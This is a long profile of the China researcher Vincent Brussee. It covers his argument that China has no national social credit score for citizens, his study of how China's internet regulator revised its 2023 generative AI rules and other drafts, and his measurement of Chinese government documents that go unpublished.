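# Vincent Brussee, researcher of China's social credit system and digital governance

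## His training, his posts and the subject he took up

Vincent Brussee is a China researcher at Leiden University in the Netherlands who studies how the Chinese state makes policy and uses data to enforce its rules. He is best known for arguing that China has no social credit score, meaning a single number that rates all of a citizen's behaviour. The country's Social Credit System is a loose collection of government databases, blacklists and rewards meant to make companies and people meet their legal obligations. Those on the blacklists have broken certain obligations and face penalties or restrictions. Brussee made his argument in a 2021 report with Katja Drinhausen, then his colleague, and at greater length in a 2023 book, *Social Credit*. He has since studied how China's internet regulator revises its draft rules, including those on generative AI, and how much Chinese government information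 people outside the country can still find.

Many of his readers are not academics. His Leiden University staff page, *Vincent Brussee*, lists appearances on BBC World News, in Foreign Policy and the South China Morning Post, and in several national outlets in Europe. By the time he began publishing, belief in a social credit score had spread far beyond people who work on China, so a correction based on the Chinese documents had a larger audience than such documents usually get.

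### Leiden, Berlin and Leiden again

Brussee took both of his degrees at Leiden: a BA in International Studies (2015–2018), cum laude, and an MA in Asian Studies (Research) (2018–2020), summa cum laude. A Dutch research master's is longer than an ordinary one and prepares students for doctoral work. Neither degree was in Chinese Studies, however much of his coursework dealt with China.

Brussee worked at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, from 2020 to 2023. His CV lists him as an analyst for the whole period, but he started as an associate analyst. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a notice of the event where he and Drinhausen presented their report, gives him that title and lists Drinhausen as a senior analyst. He was an analyst by February 2022, when MERICS published his comment on the score. An author profile from those years, China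 Observers' *Vincent Brussee*, lists his fields as the Social Credit System and the regulation of China's "digital ecosystem".

He also wrote about other subjects in Berlin. In April 2021 he and his colleague Nis Grünberg published an analysis of the 14th Five-Year Plan, the Chinese state's programme of goals for 2021 to 2025. The two also wrote a short chapter for *CPC Futures*, a 2022 volume on the Communist Party, about the Central Commission for Deepening Reform, a high-level party body that Xi Jinping chairs and that the chapter's title calls a "policy accelerator". *Authoritarian design*, a 35-page article published in the journal Asiascape: Digital Asia in 2022, is about how the design of the Chinese microblogging platform Sina Weibo, as distinct from the deletion of posts by censors, helps the authorities control information. He wrote for general readers too, about the Shanghai lockdown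 for Deutsche Welle in April 2022 and, with R. Kefferpütz, about relations between China and Russia that June. Social credit was his best-known subject in these years, but he studied how the party and the state turn priorities into policy just as much.

He returned to Leiden to pursue that second interest. In June 2023 Leiden University announced in *NWO funding for three new humanities PhD students* (2023) that he was one of 16 candidates to win money from the PhDs in Humanities programme of NWO, the Dutch research council. The 16 shared almost 3.7 million euros, about 230,000 each, and Leiden added 20 per cent for its own three. A senior scholar applies to the programme and names the candidate. Florian Schneider of the Leiden Institute for Area Studies was the applicant and Rogier Creemers the co-applicant. Creemers, whose doctorate is in law, works on China's domestic policy for digital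 technology, according to LeidenAsiaCentre's *Rogier Creemers*. He also has a part in the history of the score story, described below.

The project is titled *New challenges, new tools, new opportunities*, and its subtitle describes "a data-smart methodological framework" for studying how Chinese policy-making has changed under Xi, with the 14th Five-Year Plan as the case. Brussee argues that political tension around China and the country's own inward turn have made research there harder, but that Chinese government bodies publish policy texts in very large numbers. Researchers can collect these by web scraping, which uses a program to gather pages automatically, and then apply text-as-data methods, which involve counting and comparing thousands of documents rather than reading them one at a time. The approach was not new to him, as the 2021 report already rested on a database of national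 and provincial documents. It works only while outsiders can access the texts, and Brussee went on to study that problem in its own right.

He remained affiliated with MERICS in Berlin, whose February 2024 podcast *The challenge of obtaining information from China, with Vincent Brussee* introduces him as an associate fellow and a PhD candidate at Leiden. He was still a PhD candidate in mid-2026, according to LeidenAsiaCentre's profile *Vincent Brussee*, which also credits him with founding Reading China Better, a database of Chinese government policy documents.

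### MERICS, its money and the sanctions of March 2021

MERICS published Brussee's best-known report, with money from a foreign ministry. The institute is a non-profit with a single shareholder, the Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, according to MERICS's *Governance*. The foundation was its sole funder from 2013 to 2018. From 2019 to 2023, which includes all of Brussee's employment there, MERICS sought further money from public and private institutions, with gradual success. The foundation still supplied 66 per cent of the funding in 2023 and, according to MERICS's *Transparency*, 52.6 per cent of a budget of just under four million euros in 2024.

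Much of the rest of MERICS's funding comes from governments. Its 2024 list of sponsors includes the German Foreign Office and Chancellery, the European Commission and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Berlin also decided that year to give the institute 500,000 euros annually. Fifty-six member organisations, 24 of them private, together paid about 240,000 euros. MERICS advises the German parliament and government, and the head of the Foreign Office's Asia and Pacific division sits on its advisory board. It has been in the German lobby register since March 2022, though its rules forbid lobbying on specific legislation.

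The British Foreign Office paid for the research project behind the 2021 report. MERICS states in the report that it keeps sole editorial control and accepts no money intended to influence its findings. The report's conclusion about scores supports this claim, because it undercut a frightening story about China, a result one would hardly expect a Western government to pay for. But the funding does mean that the report is a form of policy advice, written first for officials and companies.

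China sanctioned ten people and four institutions, including MERICS, on 22 March 2021, in response to sanctions the European Union had imposed that day over human rights in Xinjiang. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused them all, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), of harming China's interests and maliciously spreading "lies and disinformation". The ten people were five members of the European Parliament, three members of national parliaments and two scholars, Adrian Zenz and Björn Jerdén. The other institutions were two EU committees and a Danish foundation. The ministry barred the individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted business with organisations connected to them. MERICS rejected the allegations. In a joint statement, SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors*,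 directors of other European institutes observed that Beijing had sanctioned academics and research institutes as well as officials and politicians, and described MERICS as Europe's largest think tank on China.

Brussee and Drinhausen's report is dated 3 March 2021, nineteen days before the sanctions. The ministry cited the EU's action over Xinjiang as its reason and did not mention social credit. There is no evidence that the report played any part.

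The ministry's wording bars "the individuals concerned", but the ban applied to MERICS staff as well. It was still in force in November 2023, when the institute's director said in Table.Media's *Mikko Huotari* (2023) that he could not foresee when they would be able to travel to China again. The pandemic had already made work on the ground all but impossible before the sanctions, so for almost all of his three years in Berlin, Brussee could not have done fieldwork in China for his employer. He already relied on documents before the ban, in the 2021 report, but after March 2021 he and his colleagues had few other ways to work.

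### The 2014 outline and the story of the score

Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, trace the Social Credit System to the early 1990s, when China was trying to develop credit ratings so that banks could lend to people and small firms with no documented financial history, especially in the countryside. In March 2007 the general office of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a social credit system to deal with commercial fraud, tax evasion, product piracy and borrowers who dodged their debts in bad faith, according to a paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. From about 2011, Drinhausen and Brussee write, officials came to treat social credit as a remedy for a much wider set of problems, including food safety scandals, pollution and corruption. A 2013 party decision included one line on social credit, about commending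 honesty and punishing dishonesty, which attracted little notice at the time, according to the China Leadership Monitor.

Seven months later, on 14 June 2014, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the document that made the system famous, the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). It went to every provincial government and every ministry, and it covers government, commerce, society and the courts. Much of its language is moral exhortation, such as the call for "a public opinion environment where keeping trust is glorious". The key term is also vague. Drinhausen and Brussee point out that the Chinese documents use several words for it, with meanings that range from financial creditworthiness through law-abiding conduct to honesty as a virtue. An English reader who sees "credit" beside "society" can easily think of a credit score for social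 behaviour.

Creemers translated the outline into English and published it on his blog, China Copyright and Media. By May 2015, English-language coverage of his translation was describing a "citizen rating system" and reporting that every adult would have a credit code by 2020. Such a code identifies a person's file and does not grade the person, but the coverage conflated the two. In October 2017, Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), drawing on an article in Wired UK, reported that China planned a national "trust score" and would start rating citizens' trustworthiness in 2020. It supported this with two sentences from the outline, neither of which mentions a score.

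The year 2020 was the end of a planning period, and ministries and provinces were supposed to have the main mechanisms in place by then. Drinhausen and Brussee observe that foreign media made it sound like the date on which one integrated system would launch.

Researchers also helped spread the story. Klabisch (2018), in *China's Social Credit Score*, described journalists and academics searching for the few known facts about the system and, more eagerly, for its most disturbing possible uses. The paper itself is subtitled "rating a people". MERICS itself had earlier published a report by Mareike Ohlberg, Bertram Lang and Shazeda Ahmed that presented the system as a design to "monitor and rate citizens and companies", according to the summary in ChinaFile's *Central Planning, Local Experiments*. Rating citizens need not mean giving each of them one number, and Chinese regulators do rate companies,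 but nothing in that description would have made a reader who already believed in the score doubt it.

In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Vincent Brussee* (2023), Brussee gave his own explanation of how China's social credit system came to be misunderstood. He said a few analysts read a very broad and vague policy document on the assumption that everything in China is about policing dissent, and confused it with "fringe and quirky experiments" in particular places. Others repeated their account, which became more garbled with each retelling. Because it confirmed what people already believed about surveillance in China, he said, "no one stopped to question it". He added that hardly anyone inside China understood the system either.

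The coverage from 2015 and 2017 fits the first half of this account well. The second half, about why people believed the story, is his judgement, and he cites no study of the coverage in the interview. He is a little hard on the people who got it wrong, because they had real material to work from. Brussee lists some of it himself in his comment of February 2022 (Brussee, in *China's social credit score*). The online retailer Alibaba ran a rating scheme, Sesame Credit, that had only an indirect connection with the government's system but looked like a working model of it. The city of Suining reportedly took points off residents for petitioning the government and for comments online, and Rongcheng had a scheme with penalties for littering and jaywalking. In late 2016 the State Council wrote that it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". A foreign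 reporter who put these together in 2017 got the scale and national reach wrong but did not make up the idea of scoring people.

Creemers, whose translation had brought the outline to English readers, questioned the story some months before Brussee and Drinhausen published their report. He reviewed the system in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat as its first phase closed at the end of 2020, noting that it had become the standard example of "Orwellian" technology and writing that the reality had "always been more prosaic".

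## Why he says China has no social credit score for citizens

Brussee disputes only the idea of one national score for every citizen. He accepts that China has a Social Credit System, that it punishes people, and that some cities have given residents points.

Accounts of the system often run together four separate things: files, blacklists, city point schemes and company ratings.

The files record legal compliance. The authorities gave every company and organisation a standard number, as citizens already had, and agencies attach their records to that number. A company's file holds its basic details, its permits and penalties, any irregularities and any official lists it appears on, according to Drinhausen and Brussee, but it has no unified score.

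Courts and agencies run many blacklists, each for its own subject. A listing hurts because of "joint punishment", under which bodies not involved in the original case add their own restrictions. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden doctoral thesis on the system, gives the example of a business that commits a minor food safety offence and may then lose access to finance, government contracts and planning approvals. The system is aimed mostly at companies, but one way it reaches individuals is that a firm's legal representative can be punished along with the firm.

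City point schemes do score residents. Suzhou's "Osmanthus Points", one of the first, scores people out of 200 and lets them exchange points for perks such as cheaper public transport and borrowing books without a deposit. Companies receive grades, which help regulators decide how closely to supervise them.

### What he and Drinhausen counted

The 2021 report draws on 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities published between 2003 and 2020, and about 1,000 more from selected cities. The two researchers also compiled blacklist data for the 28 cities that the central government had named as models in 2018 and 2019. These cities were a sensible place to look because they were meant to demonstrate the system's future, so any advanced scoring of citizens should have appeared there first.

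They found just over 700,000 people and companies on those cities' blacklists, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the combined population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the listings were for "judgment defaulters", people who refuse to repay a loan or pay a court-ordered fine even though they can afford to. The point schemes had few users: 210,059 in Xiamen (about 5 per cent of residents), 60,000 in Wuhu (1.5 per cent) and almost 1.9 million in Hangzhou (15 per cent). Each city scored by its own criteria, and the researchers knew of only two pairs of cities that recognised each other's points.

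A national score would need records to flow freely between databases, but the technology was crude. Some cities uploaded spreadsheets as news items or even as images. Most of the specialised blacklist databases passed only 10 to 25 per cent of their records to the central one, a figure the report takes from the research firm Trivium China.

The researchers estimated that even model cities produce at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident, but this number depends heavily on their judgement. Knight cites official figures for Jiangsu, the province that includes Suzhou, of 5.6 billion data points on individuals and close to 64 million citizens on file, or nearly 90 data points each. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of credit data, and readers have to trust how the researchers sorted it.

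Brussee made the argument to a general audience that September in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, an essay in Foreign Policy. He put the national total at an estimated 10 million blacklisted citizens and companies, about three quarters of them for ignoring court orders. He also explained why official statistics make the system look more powerful than it is. Large numbers help local officials win promotion, so the 28 cities together reported 10 billion pieces of data, but cities that gathered more data appeared to blacklist less. In Anqing, a single department supplied 90 per cent of the uploads. The city also recorded in great detail how a man cut through a pandemic checkpoint fence with pliers and drove over a Communist Party flagpole, doing 20 yuan of damage.

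Brussee's 2023 book, *Social Credit: The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire*, adds a history of the system from 2002 and explains its slow progress. The plan was so broad that each ministry and locality could read its own interests into it, and the administrative hierarchy hindered data sharing between departments. Reviewing the book, Von Blomberg (2023), a scholar at Cologne and Zhejiang universities, called the history the most comprehensive yet written. She also pointed out that Brussee offers a framework for describing the system but no theoretical argument of his own.

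Von Blomberg raised the concern that the Chinese government supervises Brussee's sources, which he acknowledges in the book. She thought special censorship of the subject was unlikely, because Beijing treats social credit as a prestige project and publishes new policies and reports daily. Her reasoning is more reassuring about the central government than about local governments, which have reasons to exaggerate their successes and hide their embarrassments.

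### The argument, premise by premise

In his 2022 essay, Brussee wrote that the system's main blueprints made no reference to large-scale scoring of individuals, and that the State Council first formally raised the idea in late 2016. However, the planners already had an example of scoring. Knight describes how Lian Weiliang, the official he calls the system's chief architect, met leaders from Jiangsu in 2012, two years after a county there began scoring its residents. Like Brussee, Knight places the point schemes at the system's fringes, but he also found that assessors from the national planning commission encouraged them when ranking cities and choosing models.

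The plans are also better evidence about the present than about the future. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) said there was "as yet" no single, centrally coordinated system. A year later, Drinhausen and Brussee wrote that there "will not be" a unified score. Brussee needs the rest of his argument to support such a firm prediction.

Suining, a county in Jiangsu, ran the most notorious of the city pilots, which Knight reconstructs in detail. Each resident started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose between 10 and 100 for any of 29 acts. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic violation and 100 for spreading misinformation. Those with more than 970 points got an A and those with fewer than 600 got a D, and officials were supposed to use the grades in licensing, government tenders and welfare. In March 2010 the county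 printed names, addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper. A national newspaper, Southern Metropolis Daily, attacked the scheme, and other critics compared it to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers had issued.

Brussee describes what happened to such schemes under the heading "Tried, tested, shut down". Wenzhou made ambitious plans in 2014, but the scheme it released in 2019 only encouraged good behaviour. Suzhou's idea of penalising people who cheat in online games came to nothing. In Rongcheng, volunteers reported neighbours for quarrelling or leaving snow on their porches, but the city revised its rules in 2021 so that residents had to apply to join and could only earn rewards.

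"Shut down" overstates what happened to some of these schemes. Knight found that Suining reformed its scheme rather than closing it, removing some deductions and keeping the details from the press. Five cities in Jiangsu, including Suzhou, run point schemes. Knight's thesis cites Brussee's 2022 essay among the works that debunk myths about social credit, so he is hardly hostile to Brussee's work.

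The most serious evidence against Brussee's claim comes from a city of a million people, which the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call by the pseudonym "Meritown". They studied its 2019 regulations and 45 other policy documents, did fieldwork there between 2019 and 2022, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford University brief on their 2024 paper, describes a scheme that gives every adult a score tied to their national identity number. It has 389 rules, 265 of them punitive. People with the top grade get perks such as cheaper heating, and those with the lowest face police monitoring. Seventy-one severe offences lower a person's grade at once. A quarter of these are political, and two thirds of the political ones involve petitioning the local government, which is legal.

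Meritown's system is a social credit score in almost every respect, but it applies only within the city. It does not fit the 2021 report's statement, which Drinhausen and Brussee kept in their May 2022 update, that participation in municipal scoring is "fully voluntary" and that residents can lose only minor rewards. But Liu and Rona-Tas count such systems in only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities, and Meritown's tracks the widest range of behaviour of any. Brussee is right that China has no nationwide score for citizens, though some citizens have lived under a compulsory local one.

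His third premise is that Beijing itself has restricted the system. In 2019 the central authorities said that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens, and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. In December 2020 the State Council narrowed the definition of "severe untrustworthiness" to serious violations of the law that also threaten health and safety, disrupt the market or breach national defence obligations. A year later the authorities limited the kinds of behaviour that agencies could record. Provinces followed with their own restrictions. Under Jiangsu's regulations, in force since January 2022, any finding that someone is untrustworthy must be based on a ruling or an administrative decision.

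Local officials took time to comply with central orders, though. Early in 2020, after the first central restrictions, Jiangsu told its departments to add refusal to wear a mask to their punishment systems, and Meritown began deducting 10 points for it. The fieldwork in Meritown ended in 2022, too early to show whether its penalties outlasted the later restrictions.

Brussee then argues that officials would have no use for a single score. Combining too many unrelated factors, he says, turns "big data into dumb data". In his 9DASHLINE interview, he gives the example of restaurants scored out of 1,000, with 500 points for taxes and 500 for hygiene. A restaurant that pays all its taxes but has a filthy kitchen gets 500. One that has a spotless kitchen but pays no tax also gets 500, and so does one that is mediocre at both. The tax office should visit the second restaurant and the food inspector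 the first, but neither could tell that from the score.

Meritown is a real case of the same defect. Volunteering for 300 hours earns 50 points, exactly what a resident loses for abusing a family member. The city built the score anyway, which suggests that its officials wanted it for something other than information. They added rewards for volunteering during a civic campaign and made bonus points a condition of promotion for public servants. A score can push people towards whatever officials currently favour even if nobody can tell from it what a person has done. Knight's thesis stresses the party's long-standing belief that it can mould citizens' morals, and in one of the propositions attached to it Knight writes that Big Brother "doesn't just watch" but also ranks. The restaurant example is a good argument against scores as a tool for inspectors, but a weaker one against scores as a tool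 of discipline.

Brussee's last argument concerns dissent. The state already has covert and more invasive ways to deal with people it considers a threat, including the Golden Shield and Sharp Eyes surveillance projects and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. Brussee sees no reason for it to put the whole population under such pressure, since most people pose no threat. He also thinks doing so would be risky, and cites the "white-paper protests" against forced quarantines as a sign that applying arbitrary power to everyone breeds resistance.

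Recent evidence supports him on where the state directs its most intrusive technology, and neither of the two systems described here needs a score for every citizen. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from Guizhou Normal University for a system that would use OpenAI's models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports of a person's personality traits and long-term emotional state. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* reports that a university in Chongqing has developed cameras and acoustic sensors to detect strong emotion in petitioners, though it is unclear how many such systems the authorities will put into full use.

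Social credit is less separate from political control than this premise implies. In an earlier MERICS interview, *The CCP sets the criteria for China's credit rating 'plus'*, Mareike Ohlberg agreed that there was no comprehensive national score for citizens. But she stressed that the party sets the criteria, which could include offences such as "picking quarrels", and that officials had already used the system to threaten those who did not adopt Beijing's preferred names for Taiwan. Drinhausen and Brussee concede much of this. They write that the system enforces all laws, including those on censorship, and they cite parents in Inner Mongolia whom officials threatened with blacklisting for taking their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. Brussee differs from Ohlberg mostly in emphasis, treating the political uses she put near the centre as abuses of a system built for something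 else.

### The harms he does see

Brussee's own complaint is that officials have too much discretion. He said in 2023 that many of them treated social credit as a "super police" and were ready to blacklist people for jaywalking, quarrelling with neighbours or eating on the subway. The rules often let them, as in Ningbo, where environmental regulations allowed blacklisting for any violation that the department "believes" should count. One company that had not paid a 600-yuan fine ended up on the same list as firms that had defaulted on billions. Some schools turned away children because their parents were on the list of debtors.

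People also had few legal protections against being wrongly blacklisted. In a Chinese newspaper's survey, 83.9 per cent of respondents feared that officials might blacklist them without their knowledge. In the encyclopedia article *China's Social Credit System Project*, von Blomberg explains the problem using two principles of administrative law, that a penalty should be proportionate to the offence and properly connected to it. Joint punishment is hard to reconcile with either principle, because a debtor can face restrictions that have little to do with the debt.

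During the pandemic, Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient, while Zhengzhou put every hospital assigned to treat such patients on a list of the especially trustworthy. Knight counted at least 15 provinces and 19 cities that changed their social credit rules in response to the virus. Some changes were lenient, such as a grace period for debtors who could not pay because of lockdowns. Brussee calls the pandemic "something of a reset" because Chinese media criticised the abuses, and the government, which already had similar concerns, moved faster to confine punishment to serious violations of the law.

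### Company ratings, the unfinished law and AI

He expected the part of the system that covers companies to grow. In February 2022 he wrote that over the next three years China's market regulator would start grading companies nationwide from A to D. This credit risk classification is based on how likely a firm is to break the rules and how much harm a violation would do, so a food producer ranks as riskier than a publisher of classical music. The regulator was also exploring whether to use social media discussion of a company or the age of its chief executive. A poor grade brings no automatic punishment, but it leads to more inspections, which may uncover problems that would otherwise be missed. In November 2023 he said that the scheme was still at the pilot stage and that he suspected the whole system was moving toward this kind of classification.

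Policy since then has gone broadly in the direction he expected. On 31 March 2025 the party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued 23 measures. According to the State Council, these should produce a system with unified rules covering "all types of entities". Interesse explains in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that the measures bar seriously dishonest businesses from government funds, tax incentives and issuing securities, and extend blacklists in sectors such as property and energy. That week, Table.Media reported in *Social Credit System* (2025) that the measures still contained no universal score for people or companies.

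In April 2026 the State Council issued a plan to combine the government's credit evaluations of companies with commercial ones and gradually form a single comprehensive evaluation system, according to Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026). This supports his view that rating would expand for companies rather than citizens. It is weaker support for his forecast about the market regulator's own scheme, because evaluating a firm's overall credit is different from estimating its risk of breaking rules. Von Blomberg still describes regulation based on such risk estimates as "experimental and fragmented". The plan also fits poorly with the restaurant example, because Beijing now wants to merge different kinds of information about a company.

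A national law might settle what agencies may record and punish. Officials circulated a first draft internally in December 2020, and the government published a draft in November 2022. Drinhausen and Brussee had warned that legal certainty would take years. The law was still not in force in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

Brussee's description of a system run on spreadsheets is the part of his case most likely to become outdated. In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study of governments combining social ratings with AI and predictive algorithms. Lin argues that ratings can affect people's treatment in healthcare, lending and access to government programmes, even though they may not appear to affect legal rights. Indus Age's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance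 tool, scholar warns* reports his concern that, without strict limits on data, a tool for managing risk could become one for monitoring behaviour. Lin also describes the present system as fragmented and notes that only a limited number of cities rate their residents, so he and Brussee agree on the facts. But Brussee's evidence on digitisation dates from 2020, and poor data-sharing is a much less permanent obstacle to a score than a government's lack of interest in one.

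## His research on how China makes AI rules and what outsiders can read

Brussee's argument about social credit depends on official Chinese plans, which can change a great deal between the first public version and the last. At Leiden he began to measure such changes, focusing on the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, which drafts rules on online content, data and AI. In 2023 the CAC softened its rules on generative AI far more than specialists had expected.

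### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The final version appeared on 13 July, 64 days after comments closed. In *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, Brussee (2026) calls the result a U-turn.

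The draft applied a principle the CAC uses to regulate websites, which holds whoever produces, hosts or spreads content legally responsible for it. A company offering a chatbot would have been responsible for everything the chatbot generated, whatever precautions it had taken. Brussee borrows an example from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum to show why this was nearly unworkable. A drawing of a dragon is fake because dragons do not exist, but it accurately depicts a creature from folklore. Whether it misleads anyone depends on what the user does with it, which the company cannot know in advance.

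The final version exempted research and development and any use not offered to the public, such as automating a factory. Companies that served the public now had to take "sufficient measures" against undesired content. The CAC also dropped a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan, as Teng (2023) reported for the news agency AFP, and labelled the rules "interim".

Hardly anyone expected a major overhaul. Ten experts had discussed the draft in an online forum that April, and none explicitly raised the possibility. Academics had described the CAC as dominating other ministries and caring only about security. Their work also suggested that Chinese regulators change little once a draft is public.

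Brussee and Rebecca Arcesati had offered an explanation within weeks of the final version in *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a MERICS article first published in The Diplomat in August 2023. They argued that the CAC had rarely regulated a field with so much geopolitical competition. American export controls had already made it harder for Chinese firms to buy advanced chips, and a strict rule would have held back an industry the leadership wanted to promote. Chinese experts had also objected to a clause that made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and the CAC relaxed that too. Arcesati and Brussee thought the CAC was still interested in censorship. It remained wary of chatbots for the public, while the government encouraged models for drug discovery, manufacturing and court paperwork.

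Later events fit that reading. Companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public, and 748 services had completed registration by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. So the CAC kept control over entry to the market, but the number of registrations suggests that the rules did not stifle the industry.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that the rules offer the public little protection and matter as signals to industry that help coordinate and enable AI development. Brussee puts more weight on the controls that survived. The two readings are compatible, since a government can signal support to AI companies and still decide which chatbots the public may use.

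### Comparing 25 drafts with their final versions

In a public consultation, a regulator publishes a draft rule for comment before making it final. One dramatic case cannot show what usually happens in these consultations. The CAC has consulted on almost all its new rules since the State Council required this for major regulations in 2018. People can send comments by email or letter, and for legislative documents also through a Ministry of Justice website. The CAC usually holds one round and never publishes the comments it receives, so outsiders cannot trace a particular change to a particular comment.

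To compare drafts with their final versions, Brussee used the CAC's website and a manual search to collect 49 final documents and 33 drafts from 2014 to 2023, which gave him 25 pairs. He measured how similar each pair was mainly using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across the two.

Suppose a draft reads "providers must guarantee accurate output" and the final version reads "providers must take measures toward accurate output". The two versions share four of their eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. Brussee also used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs and is less sensitive to differences in length.

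Both measures count words without considering their legal weight. An exemption for all research might add only a dozen words to a long regulation, while a harmless reorganisation could add a hundred. The generative AI rules score high on both measures, and by Brussee's they are the second most heavily amended document in the CAC's history, but a low score for another document does not show how much the regulator conceded.

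He tested four possible influences on how much a draft changes. He expected more change where the CAC had weaker policy preferences, where the subject was socially contentious, and where the technology or the method of regulation was new. He expected the involvement of other agencies to matter only a little, because the CAC was supposed to dominate them.

The clearest result was that documents changed more when he judged the CAC's preferences to be weak. Their median Jaccard similarity was 0.53, compared with 0.78 for documents on which he judged the preferences to be strong. One subheading in the article mistakenly states the reverse. The weak group consisted of documents on consumer protection, including personal data. The strong group covered censorship, the security of critical infrastructure and the CAC's own powers. He placed AI in the middle because it is politically sensitive but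 also important to the economy and to China's rivalry with the United States.

Drafts also changed more when more agencies issued the final document together. The correlation between the number of agencies and the similarity of draft and final text was −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on the cosine measure, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Seven agencies signed the generative AI rules, the second-highest number in the collection. Brussee reads this as evidence that the CAC still has to bargain with the rest of the bureaucracy.

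That is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. With 25 pairs, a correlation needs to be about 0.40 in either direction to pass the usual 5 per cent test for chance, and neither figure does. The relationship becomes much stronger when Brussee removes the Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022, which had 13 issuing agencies and barely changed. His explanation that national security left little to negotiate is reasonable, but the measures are still an exception to the pattern. He also had to assume five agencies for rules that the State Council issued in its own name.

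The eight documents he classed as new in some way, including those on blockchain and recommendation algorithms, changed about as much as the others. Drafts on contentious subjects did not change more overall either, but those on personal data changed a lot and those on online content changed little. Disputes over personal data are largely between citizens and companies, whereas disputes over online content are between people and the state.

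Brussee concludes that officials' priorities and bargaining shape the outcome more than public pressure does. In his account, consultation reveals conflicts between security and development and helps officials adjust the balance, but does not change the system's priorities. Consultation can still matter a good deal. The CAC's 2022 rules on sending data abroad were so hard to enforce that its local offices approved only a handful of applications in the first year or two, and in 2024 it reversed many of the restrictions. Officials with strong views about security would have done better to listen to businesses earlier.

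He acknowledges that twenty-five pairs are too few to establish cause and effect, and that the influences he tested overlap. He also assigned the categories by hand and had to guess at public contention because he could not see the comments. Finally, he notes that some changes may have come from closed-door meetings that continued during the consultation. This last limit most weakens the headline case, because Chinese internet companies have successfully lobbied the leadership in private before. In 2023 he and Arcesati had taken the softer AI rules as a sign that officials were "receptive to public comments and industry concerns". The later study supports the claim about industry concerns better than the one about public comments.

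### Documents that never appear, or disappear

Brussee could compare only the texts he could find, and the CAC also issues documents under its separate Communist Party name that it never opens for comment. In Leiden University's *Browsing Chinese policy documents with AI* (2023), his colleague Creemers listed closed databases and sources blocked by location among the obstacles that China researchers now face.

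Missingness is the gap between the documents a government has issued and those a researcher can find. In *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* (The China Quarterly, 2024), Brussee warned that researchers who ignore it may mistake a change in what the government publishes for a change in policy. A legal database at Peking University holds nearly 15,000 central documents from 2008 but only 2,610 from 1990. China's national rules on disclosing government information took effect in 2008, so much of that growth may come from officials publishing documents they would previously have withheld.

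A common remedy is to study shares instead of totals, such as the percentage of each year's documents that deal with technology. This works only if documents go missing at random. If officials write as many technology policies as before but publish half as many, the share will fall and the researcher will wrongly infer that officials have lost interest.

To measure the gap, Brussee scraped around 310,000 documents from more than 80 official websites between 2021 and 2023. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so if numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10 are public, number 6 is missing. Documents after the last visible number are harder to count, so he estimated them with a method known as the German tank problem. Allied statisticians used it to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a researcher has seen *k* documents and the highest number is *m*, the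 standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For the nine documents in the example, that is 10 + 10/9 − 1, or about 10.1, so there are probably none after number 10.

He found that publication rose until the mid to late 2010s and then fell. In 2018 the public could read 88 per cent of the State Council's highest-level documents, but by 2022 only 54.5 per cent. For the next series down, issued by the council's General Office, the share fell from 88 per cent in 2020 to 75 per cent in 2022. Publication of top-level documents in Henan, Shanghai, Hubei and Guangdong also reached its lowest point in at least eight years, although these declines were small compared with the gains since 2008. Late publication probably explains little of the fall, because the normal delay on the websites he checked had shrunk to between 10 and 20 days. Some of the missing documents could still come out, however,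 as a few in Henan did after two or three years.

*The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), a report for a wider readership, had given somewhat different figures that February, with a peak in 2015 and a fall from 88 to 68 per cent by 2022. The difference probably comes from how the State Council's documents were grouped. Both versions show a decline, but the year of the peak and the size of the drop are less certain than either set of figures suggests.

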